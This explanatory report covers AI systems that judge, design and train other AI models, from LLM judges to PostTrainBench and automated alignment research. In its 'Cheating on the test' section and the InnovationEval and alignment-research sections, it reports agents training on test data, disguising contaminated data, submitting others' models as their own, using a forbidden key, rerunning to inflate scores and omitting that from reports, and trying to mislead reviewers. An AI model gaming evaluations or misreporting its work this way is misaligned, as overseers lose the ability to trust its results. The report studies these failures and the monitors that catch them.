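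AI can also check the tests themselves. Bespoke Labs, a company that builds benchmarks, uses an agent to search tasks and completed attempts for reward hacking. The company says the agent has found problems in several widely used benchmarks.

In programming, passing a test is often not enough. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the code that people reviewed was ready to merge. It lacked things like documentation and adequate tests of its own. The sample was small and the model is old, but a reviewer still has to look for problems that tests don't cover.

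Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This is impressive because those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time. However, Anthropic does not give the tool's false alarm rate, and human reviewers start to ignore alarms when too many are false.

Anthropic describes these bugs as mistakes that its engineers missed, so Claude was mostly checking the work of people, whose blind spots differ from its own. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a Claude model reviewing that code may miss a larger share of the remaining bugs. A fair test would measure the reviewer separately on bugs written by people and by Claude.

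Claude also judges whether Claude's programming sessions succeed. It rated 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks as successful in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections, so it can use the user's reactions as evidence as well as Claude's work. In another comparison, a Claude judge saw how 129 research sessions had turned out and decided whether a model or the human researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model won 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher took a detour, which favored the model, and the judge's preference for writing like its own could have raised the figure further. The improvement over earlier Claude models is better evidence than the win rate itself, though newer models may also write more like the judge.

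### Calibrating a judge

A developer can find out how much to trust a judge by having people grade a small sample. The sample should come from the model the judge will grade, and the graders should not see the judge's verdicts or know who wrote the answers. At least two people should grade some of the same answers. If experts agree on only 71% of them, as they did on GDPval, the rubric may be unclear or the task may have no single right answer, and a better judge won't fix either problem.

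The next step is to calculate the judge's error rates separately for correct and wrong answers. Overall agreement with human graders is a poor guide. In the example with 20% correct answers, a judge that rejected every answer would match the human grades 80% of the time.

Suppose people grade 200 random answers and find 40 correct and 160 wrong. If the AI judge passes 36 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones, its measured pass rates are 90% and 10%. But with so few cases, the true pass rate for wrong answers could easily be from 5% to 15%. The share of passing answers that are correct could then be anywhere from 60% to 82%. To estimate this share, it is more efficient to have people grade 200 answers that passed, which narrows the range to about 63% to 76%.

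With both rates, the developer can correct the average score. If *q* is the share of answers that the judge passes, *t* its pass rate for correct answers and *f* its pass rate for wrong ones, then:

true share correct = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the example, *q* is 26%, and the formula gives (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%. This corrects the test result but can't clean the training data, because it doesn't identify which answers were wrong.

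To compare models, the developer needs to measure the judge's error rates separately for each one. Suppose two models each get 20% of answers right, and the judge passes 90% of the right answers from both. If it also passes 15% of the wrong answers from the model in its own family but only 10% of the other's, the related model will score 30% and the other 26%. To look for the causes, the developer can reverse the order of two answers, pad one, remove expressions of doubt or reword both, then check whether the verdict changes. It shouldn't if the meaning stays the same.

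If the judge does badly, the developer can rewrite the rubric or add graded examples, but then needs fresh human grades to test the new version, because it may work only on the answers used to improve it. The developer also has to keep checking the judge during training, because the mistakes of the model being trained will change as it learns what the judge accepts.

Grading 200 answers at ten minutes each and $500 an hour takes about 33 hours and costs about $17,000. Grading all 10,000 would cost about $833,000. *Benchmarking Real Work* suggests a way to cut the cost of human grading further for software tasks. A developer saves the state of a project before an engineer does a task, then has a model write the grading criteria afterwards. Because the engineer has just done the work, they can check the criteria or grade an agent's attempt much faster than someone starting from scratch.

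### The cost of checking

Grading answers can take more computing than writing them. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and the rubric has 30 criteria. If the judge rereads each answer for every criterion, it reads 600 million tokens, and a second judge doubles that. Grading all the criteria at once takes much less computing, but the judge's grade on one criterion may then affect its grades on the others.

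In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied agents that improve by changing their notes, skills or control software while their weights stay fixed. The "tax" is the number of tokens spent on finding and testing improvements, on top of those spent on the actual tasks. For three methods that test proposed changes, verification made up 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tax. These methods verified changes by running the agent again on earlier tasks, so the figures don't show how many tokens judge models would use.

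EvoSkill, one of the three methods, used 497 million tokens to recheck its existing programs during a series of 89 command-line tasks, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves. Across the experiments, between 24% and 53% of the three methods' overhead went to changes that the agents never used in later tasks.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about its recent failures and used the new version without testing it. This matched or beat the other three methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. The saving in tokens is much clearer than any advantage in accuracy, because the differences in accuracy were often tiny. On one series of 89 tasks, for example, the note beat the best other method by a single task.

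The simple method still needed to know which tasks had failed, and the benchmarks provided that information automatically. When a specialist model works on real contracts, a lawyer might have to read its answer to find out whether it failed. Skipping tests is also riskier for changes to a model's weights than for written notes, because a developer can read a bad note and delete it. Token counts probably overstate the financial cost, because about 98% of the token overhead for two of the methods came from text that the models read, and most companies charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

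## Using AI to design models and speed up training

A model's design and training code are easier to grade than a contract summary, because a program can train the model, time the run and measure its accuracy. This lets an AI system improve the design or code by repeated testing. A person chooses a measurable goal and decides which parts may change. The AI system proposes a change and a program tests it. The system keeps the best versions and varies them to produce the next proposals.

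### Architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a great deal of computing power to run an early version of this loop, seeking designs that were accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. A small network, the controller, wrote out each design one number at a time. For each layer, it chose the height, width and number of filters, the small windows through which a layer scans the image. The controller's reward depended on each trained design's accuracy on 5,000 held-back pictures.

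Each layer had four possible heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, or 64 combinations. A 15-layer network therefore had 64¹⁵ (about 10²⁷) possible designs, even without the extra connections the controller could add between layers. The search trained 12,800 designs. The best version had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly lower than the 3.74% of a similar network designed by people. Another network designed by people reached 3.46% in the same comparison.

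According to the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, the work used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, or about 269,000 GPU-hours. It needed so many trials partly because the controller started with random weights and had no information about image recognition. People had fixed the kinds of layer in advance, so the search could not have found a fundamentally different kind of model.

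### How AlphaEvolve works

A language model starts out trained on a great deal of code and research, and it can rewrite a program instead of choosing from a list. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models in place of the controller.

The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The starting program can be crude. In each round, software picks some earlier programs from a database and shows them to Gemini models along with their scores. The models propose edits, each giving the exact lines to remove and their replacements. A smaller, faster model supplies many ideas, and a larger one fewer but better ones. Software applies each edit, runs the scoring function and stores the new program with its scores.

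In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier. The language model suggests using six blocks of layers instead of three and penalizing large weights, then writes the code for both changes. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because an approach that scores poorly now may lead to a better result later.

AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours, so AlphaEvolve can run easier tests first. If a one-hour test eliminated 90% of the candidates, the total would fall to 11,000 hours, although the test might also reject some good ideas.

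The system has found new mathematics as well as faster code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method had stood for 56 years and needed 49. But the system works only where a program can grade the result, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

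Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic calculation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best way to divide them depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve had no details of the hardware and worked only from measured running times. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

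These two figures imply how much of the training time the kernel had used. Let *s* be its share of the total and *k* the factor by which it became faster. If the original training time is 1, then:

new training time = (1 − s) + s/k

time saved = s(1 − 1/k)

With *k* = 1.23, the kernel takes 18.7% less time, so a 1% total saving means *s* is about 5.3%. A DeepMind researcher told VentureBeat that the team had improved the kernel's running time by 23%. If that means it took 23% less time, *s* is about 4.3%. Either way, the kernel took roughly 5% of the training time. The estimate is loose because Google gives the saving only as a round 1%.

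The rest of the training takes as long as before, which limits the total saving however fast the kernel becomes:

| Speed of the improved part | Time saved if it took 5% of training | Time saved if it took 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 0.9% | 9% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5% | 25% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.5% | 45% |
| Instant | 5% | 50% |

To halve training time, a developer has to speed up many different parts of the process. Even so, a 1% saving is worth $1 million on a $100 million training run, and later runs that use the faster kernel benefit too.

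Improvements that affect a whole process lose less in this way. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes OpenAI saying that its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a "speculator". This is a small specialist model that guesses the next few tokens so that a large model only has to check them. OpenAI says the resulting improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

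### Racing to train a small model

AI achieves much larger speed-ups when it can rewrite all of a small training program. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

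This is strong evidence of rapid progress, since the task stayed the same. The human figure is the time a person needs to reach a given speed, not the most a person could achieve, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person. A 52-fold speed-up removes 98% of the running time, so the original code must have been very inefficient. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's test uses ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Engineers have already tuned the code used in large training runs, so similar gains there are very unlikely.

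Autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses an agent for the same sort of work. METR (2026) mentions that Autoresearch sped up nanochat, a small language-model project, but the speedup doesn't show how agents compare with people who have spent months on the same problem.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR classified every record by where its ideas came from, with help from Claude Code. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times as fast, and new ideas made it 1.6 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors account for roughly the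 whole speed-up.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate in originality, but most of the human progress also came from such contributions. Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. The official history also leaves out failed attempts, how much computing the agents used and how closely people directed them. In July, METR (2026) said that it is also hard to generalise from the results of AlphaEvolve and similar systems, because people mostly report the successes.

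The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed. By then, 82 records had produced a 33-fold speed-up, equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At that rate, the whole effort would have taken around 5,600 hours and cost almost $900,000, though METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

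By August, METR had counted five AI contributions to the contest but still could not tell whether progress had accelerated. It found no clear acceleration in any of the seven long-running public efforts to improve algorithms that it looked at, which included chess programs and data compression. This is surprising given how often people announce new AI optimisations. One possible explanation is that AI companies keep their best discoveries to themselves.

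Agents had more computing power in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Contestants may change only the optimiser, which turns gradients into changes to the weights, and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The better agent got training down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

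In August, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access, so they couldn't read other people's entries. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and by then the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days:

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 82% of the gap

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Most had similar ideas and differed mainly in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea for a failure caused by a mistake in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique for this reason. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried old ideas after other parts of the method had changed. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so small differences between models mean little.

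### Inventing a training method

Agents could do well in the speedrun by combining and tuning known ideas. For InnovationEval, Owen and Bye instead asked them to invent a post-training method. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

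By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and left out gains from practices outside the task, the figure fell to 15%. The method also seemed to copy techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported better results, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation between them. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even though nothing has improved. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its report,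 and Sol left its own out entirely. People therefore had to check all the results, so the agents saved less labour.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. SDPO was a successful idea that its inventors had chosen to publish, and many human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours would also find nothing comparable. So a score of 15% doesn't mean the agent was 15% as good as a typical researcher.

In the follow-up tests, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they didn't have to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. In a separate test, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result. The agents clearly had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with one.

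Agents did much better on an open problem for which people had already defined a good score. Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak model's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

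This result shows that agents can do more than tune existing code. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and it may work mainly in the small setting where the agents tested it.

### Why the cost and noise of a test matter

The gap between the speed tests and InnovationEval exists partly because an agent can learn more from each experiment in the speed tests. A program can time a small piece of code in seconds and get almost the same answer each time. Testing a training method may take many GPU-hours, and the result depends partly on chance.

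Suppose an agent runs an old and a new method *n* times each, and the scores for each method have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For a true improvement *d* to be twice the standard error, the agent needs:

n = 8σ²/d²

If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting a 1-point improvement takes eight runs of each method, or 16 in total. Detecting a half-point improvement takes 64 in total. At 20 GPU-hours per run, those 64 runs would use 1,280 of an agent's 3,000 GPU-hours to test one idea. An agent that tries each idea once can test many more, but it will often keep bad ideas and reject good ones.

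Better experiments can reduce the noise. In the speedrun, much of it comes from the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and other random choices. In Prime Intellect's trial, many agents worked out that comparing two methods on the same seed would let them detect smaller improvements without extra runs. To stop agents from winning by luck, the company accepted a record only if the average of eight runs with fixed seeds beat the target by a set margin. A method no better than the target had about a one in a thousand chance of passing.

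Even a precise score may not measure what the developer wants. Code that runs faster and still gives the right results is what the developer asked for, but a new training method is useful only if it also works on other tasks and larger models, and testing that costs far more. Some methods do transfer from small models to large ones, such as Muon, an optimiser that people invented for the NanoGPT speedrun and that later helped to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But METR warns that what helps a model with 124 million weights may not matter for one with more than 100 billion.

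### Models that edit themselves

Some researchers have had an AI system use this loop on itself. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview in Chinese, describes AIDE², a research agent that rewrote its own program for eight days and found seven improvements. Each accepted version carried out the next round of work. Changes were kept or rejected based on hidden tests. On tasks outside the search, the final version matched or beat an agent engineered by people. AIDE² changed the software around its language model, not the model's weights.

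In November 2026, two groups had models edit their weights directly, without calculating gradients. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to mathematics problems and tools for reading and changing its weights. One operation replaces a weight matrix *W* with:

W − αuuᵀW

Here *u* is a unit vector for a direction in the model's internal calculations, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The edit multiplies the part of the matrix's output along *u* by 1 − α and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a direction is unusually active when the model gets stuck, weakening it may help.

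The model wrote an edit, tested it against the original on the same problems and seeds, then submitted or withdrew it. It withdrew the edit in five of eight sessions. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At least part of this gain came from the edited model running out of space less often before finishing an answer. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit probably helped the model use knowledge it already had rather than teaching it new mathematics.

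The smaller models all failed. One with 2 billion weights made no edit, and one with 4 billion withdrew its harmful edits. A model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, despite poor results in its own tests. The largest model started each session from the original weights, so its edits did not build on those from earlier sessions.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let edits accumulate over five generations. In each generation, eight sessions of the current model each wrote one edit. Software scored the edits on 500 hidden problems, with four answers per problem, and merged the best edit if it beat the current model by any margin. The edited model then wrote the next set of edits. The score on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%.

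Some of that gain was probably luck. The third edit improved the score by only 0.1 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. When software picks the best of eight candidates and accepts any increase in score, an edit that does nothing useful can easily pass. No edit passed in the fifth generation. On 500 separate problems not used to choose the edits, accuracy rose by only 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

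## Agents that carry out a whole training job

An agent that builds a specialist model by itself has to find data, choose a training method, fix whatever breaks and decide when to stop. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested agents on this whole job by giving them a model and a goal and letting them work without human help for up to ten hours.

### The test and its scores

Each job starts from a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained. The agent also gets a target benchmark, internet access and one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings. It can score its model on the benchmark any number of times, but it may not train on the benchmark's questions, change the scoring program or submit a model built from any other starting point.

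The test pairs each of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion weights, with each of seven benchmarks, making 28 jobs. Unlike InnovationEval, it doesn't require a new training method. Every agent relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning, and only Claude models added reinforcement learning as a second stage.

To combine the benchmarks, Rank and colleagues weight each one by the inverse of the gap between the untrained models and the versions their developers had tuned:

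weight ∝ 1 / (official score − untrained score)

Closing the whole gap on any benchmark therefore adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%, so the agent closed about 36% of the gap:

(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
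|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
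| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1%, achieving about two thirds of the agent's gain. Training made a large difference only in function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to a software tool. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the untrained models given examples scored slightly higher than the models the agent trained.

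Base models often fail these tests because they don't answer in the required form. They scored 8.5% on the multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would give 25%. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers could fairly easily raise the average to around 30%. A score in the twenties is therefore good evidence that an agent can run a training job, but only weak evidence that it can teach a model much.

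### One job from start to finish

In one of the jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, better at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent wrote a seven-step plan and ran the untrained model on 20 problems, but the model solved none of them.

The agent then searched the web for programming examples and wrote a fine-tuning program that trained an adapter. It also wrote a filter to discard any example containing one of more than 70 function names from the test. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes with 38% of the work done. According to the progress display, the full run would have taken almost 15 hours, longer than the ten hours available.

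With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. The new model wouldn't load, because Gemma 3 also handles images and needed a settings file that the agent hadn't saved. The agent copied the file from the original model, and the trained model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The untrained model had solved only 0.5% with examples in the prompt, so training produced a gain that prompting had not.

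The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude fees. With the GPU at $2.50 to $3 an hour, the total was about $28 to $33. Claude Opus 4.6 was more expensive, at $600 to $750 for a full set of jobs, or up to $27 each, but the total was still less than $60 per specialist. If only one job in ten produced a usable model, each usable model would cost less than $600. Under the fixed-cost model, even very small recurring tasks would be worth automating at that price.

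But these jobs came with a benchmark someone else had already built. For a model that reads contracts, having lawyers grade 200 answers would cost about $17,000, roughly 300 times as much as the training. The models are also tiny by current standards, and larger ones need more than one GPU.

### Why narrow targets favour agents

GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. An agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. The agents had ten GPU-hours for post-training, which typically takes developers thousands of GPU-hours.

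The developers had a much harder problem because they wanted one model that could hold a conversation, reason, write code, use several languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agent had to improve only one of these abilities and wasn't penalized if the others got worse. Rank and colleagues didn't measure how the other abilities changed.

Function calling also suits an agent particularly well. The benchmark uses simple requests that each need one call, and software checks whether the function and its arguments are exactly right, so the agent can soon see whether a change has worked. Public datasets contain many similar examples to train on. In creative writing, where a judge model compares answers, no agent averaged much above 10%, while the official models averaged 70%.

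A third reported win is doubtful. An agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 33% on the science questions, compared with 31% for the official version, but with 448 questions, this 2-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points.

For someone who only needs function calls, the narrower model may well be the better product. This supports building cheap specialists more than it supports the idea that agents can replace a company's post-training team. *Athanor* (2026) addresses the harder problem. It has a team of agents work for days on a single generalist model, which has no stronger model to learn from.

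### Cheating on the test

An agent with internet access can often find the test questions. Rank and colleagues therefore had another agent inspect the code from each job, and any job it flagged received the untrained model's score. In one batch of evaluations, it flagged 23 cases of contamination (the use of test material in training) across five agents.

Some of the cheating was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times and wrote in a comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 put exact test problems into data it labelled as synthetic, and in one case disguised them by changing the function names. It also looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples for them. Kimi K2.5 stopped training and submitted the official version of its model as its own work.

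Other violations may have come from forgetting. Two and a half hours into a job, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an API key meant for scoring. At about the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it used the key to generate training data. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could see.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had the best score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6%, and no flags, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

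The 89% on function calling is also somewhat suspect, because the same agent had trained on that benchmark's test data in jobs with three of the four base models. It apparently did so because the public copy labels the test questions "train". But several later agents averaged more than 90% across all four models, so the claim about narrow targets no longer depends on that result.

### Better procedures and better agents

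Many failures in these jobs are ordinary engineering mistakes that people have known how to avoid for years. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) presents this knowledge as procedures and scripts for agents to follow. Separate sets cover data preparation, training, evaluation, and planning and record-keeping. The data preparation set includes a check that the examples match the format of the test. After each attempt, the agent must look at sample answers and decide whether the data, the training or the answer format caused the failures.

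These procedures raised GPT-5.4's average from 23.21% to 26.94%, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.13% to 19.58%. People prepared the procedures once and agents could reuse them in every job, so the human work per specialist falls as the number of jobs grows.

Yu and colleagues also removed one set of procedures at a time, using only the Qwen3-4B base model. The full system scored 32.6%. Without the data procedures it scored 29.1%, without planning and records 24.1%, without evaluation 24.0% and without training 20.2%. An agent with no procedures scored 26.7%, higher than three of the four incomplete systems. The instructions left in those systems may have depended on files or steps that were missing. Chance may also explain some of the differences, since GPT-5.4's scores on the full benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs.

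*TrainExplorer* (2026) addresses two other weaknesses. Agents tend to keep adjusting the first method they try, and they often change several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped. Its planning agent first selects possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Three other agents then propose changes, carry them out and analyse the results. Each new experiment changes only one component of an earlier one.

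With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, TrainExplorer averaged 39.02%, compared with 31.70% for the same model in Claude Code, a general programming tool. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source from one training run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On one base model, removing the planning stage lowered TrainExplorer's average from 37.77% to 32.51%, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.22%. Planning and making one change at a time both seem to help, though results from a single base model are weak evidence of how much.

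That 39.02% appears to be the highest published score on the full benchmark as of November 2026, and it closes about 72% of the gap to the official models. *TrainExplorer* beat those models on function calling (92% against 85%) and came fairly close on school mathematics (78.5% against 87%). It was far behind on competition mathematics (11.4% against 29.2%) and creative writing (34.7% against 70.2%). The score is also well above what putting examples in a prompt achieves, so agents are now doing much more than correcting the format of answers.

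Better underlying models have improved results at least as much as better procedures have. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.23% in OpenAI's ordinary programming tool, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.4 in March. None of these results come from the strongest models of late 2026, so they probably understate what agents can do.

Agents can also be trained on records of training jobs. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice jobs. Leading models attempted the jobs, and the team kept 324 sessions that used sound methods and produced a measurable improvement. Fine-tuning on these sessions raised the PostTrainBench score of an agent with 35 billion weights from 13.08% to 29.95%. In the same setup, GLM-5.2 scored 29.52% and GPT-5.5 scored 27.80%.

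A successful job can still contain bad decisions, and an agent that imitates the whole record learns those too. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade the individual decisions in 350 successful jobs. Training GLM-5.3 on the complete records raised its score from 36.56 to 45.61, and leaving out the messages linked to poor decisions raised it to 48.24. These scores can't be compared with TrainExplorer's 39.02, because *RSI-Prime* used six tasks and only Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the four base models. With examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% on the original seven tasks before any training.

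### Weak teachers and strong students

PostTrainBench mostly rewards applying known methods well. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave agents an open research problem with an equally clear score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing their findings, to improve how a model with 4 billion weights learns from the answers of a weaker one with half a billion. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers, who refined four earlier methods, closed 23% of the gap, and the agents closed 97%. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would bring the strong one to 80%, the humans' result would correspond to 64.6% accuracy and the agents' to 79.4%.

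The agents got better results than the two researchers, but it is less clear that they were cheaper. If the researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, the rate in a later Anthropic study. The agents cost about the same, $18,000, but worked for 800 hours, about seven times as long.

The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems the agents had not used, but only 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea there, with a simple scoring method, so the result doesn't rule out better transfer. But it does show that a method that succeeds on two small models may not work on a production model.

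People also contributed more than the 97% suggests. They chose this problem because its single objective score made it unusually easy to automate. They also gave each agent a different vague starting point. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The agents also did much worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of research steps. The procedures that helped in AutoTrainess mainly prevented technical errors, whereas Anthropic's sequence restricted how the agents explored.

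The agents looked for shortcuts here too. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In programming, another ran the code to see whether it worked instead of having the student predict this. Anthropic disqualified both entries. These tricks might be useful in a real product, but they don't help a weak model supervise a strong one.

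### Training away known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

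The design guards against several problems in PostTrainBench. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short description of its method, which a monitor compared with the code. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, *c* is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closed. The overall score is the geometric mean:

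(c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by fixing only the easiest version of a problem.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking). They also improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve results on just one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. PostTrainBench specialists may have the same problem, because an agent tunes each one to a single benchmark.

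For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On the seven behaviours they chose, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct contest. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost around $960 before GPU time.

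A later check of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cases of cheating.

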